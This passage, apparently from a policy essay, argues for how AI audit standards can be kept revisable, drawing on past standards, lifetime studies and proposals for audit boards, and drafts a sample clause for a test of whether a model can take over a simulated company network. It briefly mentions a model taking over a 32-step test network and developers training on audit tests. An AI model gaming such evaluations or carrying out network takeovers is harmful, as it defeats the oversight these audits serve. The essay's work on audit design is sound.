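The payment-card council controlled both the text of its standard and how people used it. Card companies can charge a shop more, or stop processing its payments, if it doesn't comply. NIST lacked the second kind of control, so it could rewrite its password advice but not the thousands of contracts and checklists that had copied the earlier version. Sole control of the text is not enough to explain the payment-card repair, because the PCAOB, NIST and California each had it too and took between 14 and 39 years to replace their texts.

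The council also had a reason to hurry. Card companies and banks bear much of the cost of card fraud, so the people who control the standard lose money when it is weak. Carmakers, by contrast, gained from a weak emissions test, and drivers paid for the extra fuel.

Visible failures seem to matter a great deal in getting a flawed standard changed. Engineers could reproduce the POODLE attack themselves, and the Tribune's investigation brought about change in two years after decades of fire experiments had failed to. The harm from bad password rules was spread over millions of accounts, and no single breach could be shown to result from the rule that passwords be changed every 90 days. AI audits could have the same problem. If a model helps with an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether a better audit would have caught the fault.

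A fixed withdrawal date helped in the payment case even though the council missed the first one. It gave companies a deadline to plan for, and every extension required a public decision. OSHA set no end date for the old sign standards, so employers can keep using them indefinitely. But a withdrawal date works only if a usable alternative exists. Companies had a better version of TLS to move to, while EU lawmakers who disliked the old car test in 2009 had nothing ready to replace it.

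### How long standards usually last

People remember these standards because something went wrong with them. The cases show that weak standards can persist and how they do so, but not how often. A list built around the ASME boiler code, which has a new edition every two years, would have looked much more encouraging. To estimate the frequency, researchers need a large set of standards that includes unremarkable ones.

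Tamura (2018), in *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards*, studied 14,148 Japanese industrial standards. By law, a government committee reviews each one about every five years and decides whether to keep it. The average standard had nevertheless lasted about 30 years, counting those still in force. Only 4,508 had been withdrawn by 2014, so regular reviews evidently don't guarantee that standards are replaced often.

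Legal citation made by far the largest difference. At any given time, a standard cited in law was about 97% less likely to be withdrawn than a comparable uncited one. If the committee withdrew 3% of uncited standards in a year, it would withdraw about 0.08% of the cited ones, or one in 1,200.

Withdrawal rates also varied by subject. AI-related standards had a withdrawal rate 1.7 times that of civil-engineering standards, and management-system standards had a rate 2.1 times as high as civil-engineering standards. If the effects of subject and legal citation multiply, as Tamura's model assumes, an AI standard cited in law would have about 5% of the withdrawal rate of an uncited civil-engineering standard, so legal citation would have a much larger effect than the speed of the technology.

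There are good reasons not to take that figure literally. Lawmakers may choose to cite standards that would have lasted anyway, and may remove a citation once they know a standard will be withdrawn. The 105 AI-related standards mostly covered matters such as image processing and databases, which have little in common with frontier audits. Withdrawal is also a crude measure, because a committee can rewrite a standard thoroughly without withdrawing it.

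In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann address this last problem by separating upgrades from replacements. They tracked more than 3,500 information and communication technology standards published between 1988 and 2008 to study the effect of essential patents, which anyone who follows the standard necessarily infringes. Owners of such patents can earn royalties for as long as the standard lasts. Among standards with these patents, there were 21 replacements and 350 upgrades, compared with the roughly 42 replacements and 192 upgrades that the records of similar standards would have predicted.

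Patent owners therefore seem to keep a standard in use partly by improving it, which is good for users. But the upgrades didn't fully explain why standards weren't replaced, and Baron and colleagues see some evidence that vested interests also slowed change. An audit standard can create similar interests without patents. A firm that sells tests, training or insurance built around one standard has reason to support small improvements to it and oppose a new approach.

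*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, an exploratory study of a European database, finds that faster technological change shortens standards' lives. This agrees with Tamura's result for AI and is evidence against the fear that a field changing as fast as AI will keep its first standards for decades. But none of the three studies measured whether the long-lived standards were good. A 30-year-old standard for steel bolts may have lasted because nothing better exists, so the share of standards that persist despite a better alternative remains unknown.

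## When to write standards and how to keep them revisable

Nobody knows how often standards outlast their usefulness, so we can't use history to decide whether to write AI audit standards now or wait. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early on, people can still steer a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

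This dilemma fits frontier AI imperfectly. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions whether its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power still hold. For example, early control requires someone with the power to steer the technology, but in most cases nobody can stop a developer from releasing a frontier model. Waiting may not bring enough knowledge either, because the models keep changing.

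Collingridge advised preferring decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He also favoured technologies that let people find and fix a mistake before it does much damage. Suppose a poor audit test lets through ten preventable incidents a year. It will let through fewer than two if auditors replace it within 60 days, but 50 if they take five years. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge didn't explain how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence. That gap matters for audits because somebody has to decide that a test is poor.

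### Whether to start now

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish rough safety rules early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. A mature understanding of AI risk could take decades, and he thinks trying out imperfect rules may be the fastest way to reach it. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises extra protections if a model develops a specified dangerous ability. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

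Karnofsky is probably right that practice teaches things that study alone would miss. METR learned during its OpenAI investigation that the company's first set of transcripts came from a narrow search, and a future standard could require a broader sample from the start. But the case for releasing rules early also depends on companies revising them, and on the revisions being improvements. A weak safety rule may cause no visible trouble for years, so a company may not notice it as soon as it would notice that customers dislike a product. Karnofsky found few public revisions by December 2024, one of which made Anthropic's policy more flexible. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such changes may be sensible, but someone outside the company should also judge them.

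Karnofsky accepts that governments can't revise laws as easily as companies revise promises. He suggests that lawmakers require audits but leave the details to companies, set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on AI lawsuits. Illinois has mostly taken the first approach, requiring audits against developers' own frameworks.

Cihon (2019) argues in *Standards for AI Governance* that standards can spread good practice worldwide and give governments something to enforce. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per site. Cihon urged AI researchers to join standards committees before standard-setting for AI became as political as it had for 5G mobile networks. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung later renewed the call, pointing out that American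 lawmakers often cite standards that private bodies have already written, so a good safety practice may never reach the law if nobody has turned it into a standard.

Cihon doubts that standards do much to change the leading companies, and wrote in a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues that it is difficult for standards "to influence the vanguard". ISO 14001 mainly spread good practice to middling firms, and companies have little commercial reason to adopt standards for basic research. The case for early standards is therefore strongest for developers a few months behind the leaders, because these developers may soon have equally dangerous models but less experience of making them safe. Changing what the leaders do will probably take a legal requirement.

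International standards can also limit governments, because World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to use suitable international standards in their technical regulations. Cihon counts this as a way to spread good standards, but it could also help a company challenge a national audit law that is stricter than a weak international standard. This risk seems modest, because the rules allow exceptions for urgent safety problems and scholars disagree about whether the rules cover purely digital products.

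Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board instead of fixed standards. Auditors could ask the board how a principle applies to a new case, much as accountants ask the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and get an answer without waiting for a new edition of the standards. The board could also declare a requirement obsolete, which nobody can currently do for the many overlapping AI standards.

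A permanent board helps only if it revises its standards. The PCAOB was slow to replace its interim standards, while ASME revises its boiler code on a fixed schedule, which suggests that a board needs deadlines as well as the power to revise. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board wouldn't by itself prevent capture, but they expect open meetings and records to make a lack of progress easier to see. Rubio-Licht quotes Hassabis's call for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", so the industry may also be open to a permanent board. Developers and their critics could still disagree about who should sit on it.

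Waiting could also entrench companies' own policies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) overstates this risk when it warns that nobody can retrofit a common system once corporate standards have taken hold. American states with conflicting boiler rules did eventually adopt a common code, though it took them a long time.

All this favours writing the slow-changing parts of an audit standard now, including the rules on access. Drafters who aren't sure how much access auditors need should ask for more, because an auditor can easily skip an unnecessary interview but may be unable to add one that a contract forbids. Drafters can also write tests now, provided somebody can replace those tests quickly.

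### Separate methods and end dates

Brundage and colleagues recommend setting durable goals and updating practices as AI changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines robustness standards for the EU's AI Act, proposes a stable general standard linked to a repository of recommended methods. Anyone with a stake could propose additions to the repository. *Position* (2026) compares the idea to releasing new versions of software.

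Separating the methods from the goals reduces delay and makes switching easier, because a test can be replaced without changing the contracts and access rules around it. It does little to prevent capture, since a developer could propose an easy test for the repository. An independent body would have to vet the entries, which takes money and experts. Frequent changes also make results hard to compare from year to year. Auditors could run both the old and new tests for one round, but that would duplicate some of the work.

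Japan reviews its standards regularly, but a standard stays in force unless the committee withdraws it. An expiry date puts more pressure on a slow committee, because the standard lapses unless the committee renews it.

A shared withdrawal date also helps with lock-in in the strict sense, because none of the ten developers in the earlier example would have to switch alone. But the old method may expire before a new one is ready. Committees will then be tempted to keep renewing the old one, so the standard should limit each renewal to a few months and require the committee to publish its reason.

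### How the law treats the standard

A dynamic legal reference would have kept OSHA's rules up to date, but it lets a private committee change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues list weaker democratic accountability and a higher risk of industry capture among the drawbacks of relying on private standards. Courts in some American states have also struck down laws that adopted future editions of a private standard.

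As a compromise, each new edition could take legal effect after 60 days unless a government agency objects and gives its reasons. The government could still reject a bad edition, and an old one would no longer stay in force just because the agency did nothing. But the agency would need staff who could spot a bad edition within 60 days.

Lawmakers can also make a standard a minimum instead of a safe harbour. A developer that fails the audit has broken the rule, but one that passes can still lose a lawsuit if it ignored a danger that the audit missed. This weakens one motive for capturing the committee, because a lenient standard no longer protects anyone from liability. It also removes the legal advantage that could keep all ten developers on the weak standard. However, fewer developers may volunteer for audits, and careful ones can't be sure in advance that they have done enough.

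Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would make things worse for almost everyone. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented. They are more supportive of protecting auditors who work in good faith. A small auditor may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer can sue it over a critical report. Protecting the auditor also gives the developer no reason to defend a weak standard.

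### Freedom to go beyond the checklist

An auditor who reads about a new attack in March should be able to test for it in April, even if the standards committee won't meet until autumn. This is one reason to give auditors freedom over methods and scope, as Brundage and colleagues propose. O'Keefe and colleagues would prohibit companies from inferring that a system is safe merely because it meets every item on a checklist.

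Letting auditors choose their own tests reduces the harm from a slow standards committee, but it makes audits harder to compare and their cost harder to predict. A lenient auditor could also use this freedom to avoid awkward tests. A standard can limit these problems by letting auditors add tests but not drop required ones, and by reserving a fixed share of the work, such as 40 hours out of 400, for tests of the auditor's choice. The auditor should record the method and pass condition of each planned test before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could accuse the auditor of trying tests until one failed.

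### Evidence that a standard needs to change

A pilot lets a committee find a bad requirement before anyone has invested in it. This addresses the problem of immature methods and prevents some lock-in later. The audits that six companies have promised the White House could serve as pilots if the companies published which methods their auditors used and where those methods failed. However, pilots take months, and the developers who volunteer are likely to be the most cooperative, so a method that works on them may fail on a company with something to hide.

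*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a risk-management standard must reduce harm to be credible. Most pilots are too short to measure whether a standard does this, but they can show whether auditors agree with one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two auditors separately judge the same 100 criteria and agree on 90 of them. If each passes 90% of the criteria, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

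A low score shows that some criteria need rewriting, and makes vague wording harder to defend for a developer that benefits from it. The main drawback of this test is that a second auditor has to repeat at least part of the work. A high score doesn't prove that a criterion is useful, as the password-expiry rule showed. Experts can also agree on something false. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s became the basis for a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

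Incidents can reveal problems that auditors miss, so a serious one could trigger a review of the standard as well as of the company. Within 90 days, the standards committee would have to publish whether a competent audit under the standard would have caught the fault. This would reduce delay, because committees tend to act faster after a visible failure. But they may focus too much on the most recent attack, and many attacks never become public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends regular reviews and continuing contact with the security teams that encounter new attacks. Many of those teams work for developers, who would then influence what the committee hears.

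### Rewriting a clause that names a test

Suppose a standard contains this invented clause:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall have an independent auditor run it on Network A, a simulated company network. If the model takes over the network, the developer shall apply its strictest safeguards.

The clause is easy to verify, but the test loses its value once every leading model can take over Network A. Developers may also train on it. Nobody has a duty to replace it, and a law that cites the clause would make it even harder to change. A more durable version might read:

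> 1. Before releasing a model, the developer shall have an independent auditor measure how well the model, with its safeguards off, can attack a company network without human help. The developer shall apply the safeguards that the annex requires for that result.
> 2. The annex shall name the current test, initially Network A, and a harder reserve test.
> 3. The test panel shall review the current test at least every 12 months, and also whenever a model completes the test, the panel learns that a developer has trained on it, or a real attack succeeds by a method that the test omits.
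> 4. The panel shall publish its recommendation within 30 days of starting a review. The oversight board shall decide within another 30 days.
> 5. If the board misses its deadline, the reserve test shall replace the current one.
> 6. No new audit shall use a withdrawn test. Audits already under way may finish with it within 60 days.
> 7. A change of test shall not reduce the safeguards required for any result on an earlier test unless the government approves the reduction after public comment.

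The panel would consist of people from government institutes, audit organisations and universities who build and run such tests. Developers could advise it but not vote. The board could be the PCAOB-like overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose. The reserve test matters most if the board is slow or captured, because it prevents a developer that likes the old test from keeping it by delaying the vote.

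Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's 32-step network in April 2026. If this clause had been in force then, with that network as Network A, the board would have had to decide by June. At the doubling rate the institute estimated in February, the tasks models can handle become only about a third longer in 60 days.

Even with the clause, the panel might have had no harder test to put in reserve by December, when two models had solved the institute's hardest network. Under point 7, any model that could take over Network A would still need the strictest safeguards while the panel built a new test.

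### Small firms and weaker rules

Frequent revision is expensive, especially for small firms. Suppose each new test costs a developer $50,000 in staff time, and the board changes the test four times a year. The total of $200,000 is 4% of revenue for a start-up with $5 million a year, but 0.04% for a developer with $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law.

The clause could exempt developers below such a threshold unless their models were unusually capable, and a start-up that builds on another company's model could rely partly on that company's audit. The board could also limit routine changes to two fixed dates a year. *Position* points out that having no common standard also burdens developers, who must then adapt the same system to each jurisdiction's reporting rules and risk categories. Small audit firms may have more trouble than small developers, since they would have to learn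 every new test but have fewer clients to share the cost. The board could help by giving accredited auditors free test software and training.

Easy revision also makes good rules easier to weaken. Karnofsky notes that every change to legislation starts a new political battle, perhaps with a different balance of power. That slows improvements, but it also protects strong rules from companies that want weaker ones. Point 7 of the rewritten clause is meant to keep some of that protection by making it harder to relax rules than to change them in other ways.

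A change can weaken a rule even when it seems to make the rule stricter. If Network A were replaced with a harder network, a model that could take over only the easier one might no longer be subject to the strictest safeguards. Point 7 is therefore based on the safeguards a model needs, not the difficulty of the test.

Some strict rules should also be dropped. California's old furniture test led to toxic chemicals in millions of homes, and a complete ban on relaxing it would have kept them there longer. Point 7 therefore allows the government to approve weaker safeguards after public comment. A government that only wanted to please developers could use the same power, but it would have to do so openly, after the panel's recommendation had been published.
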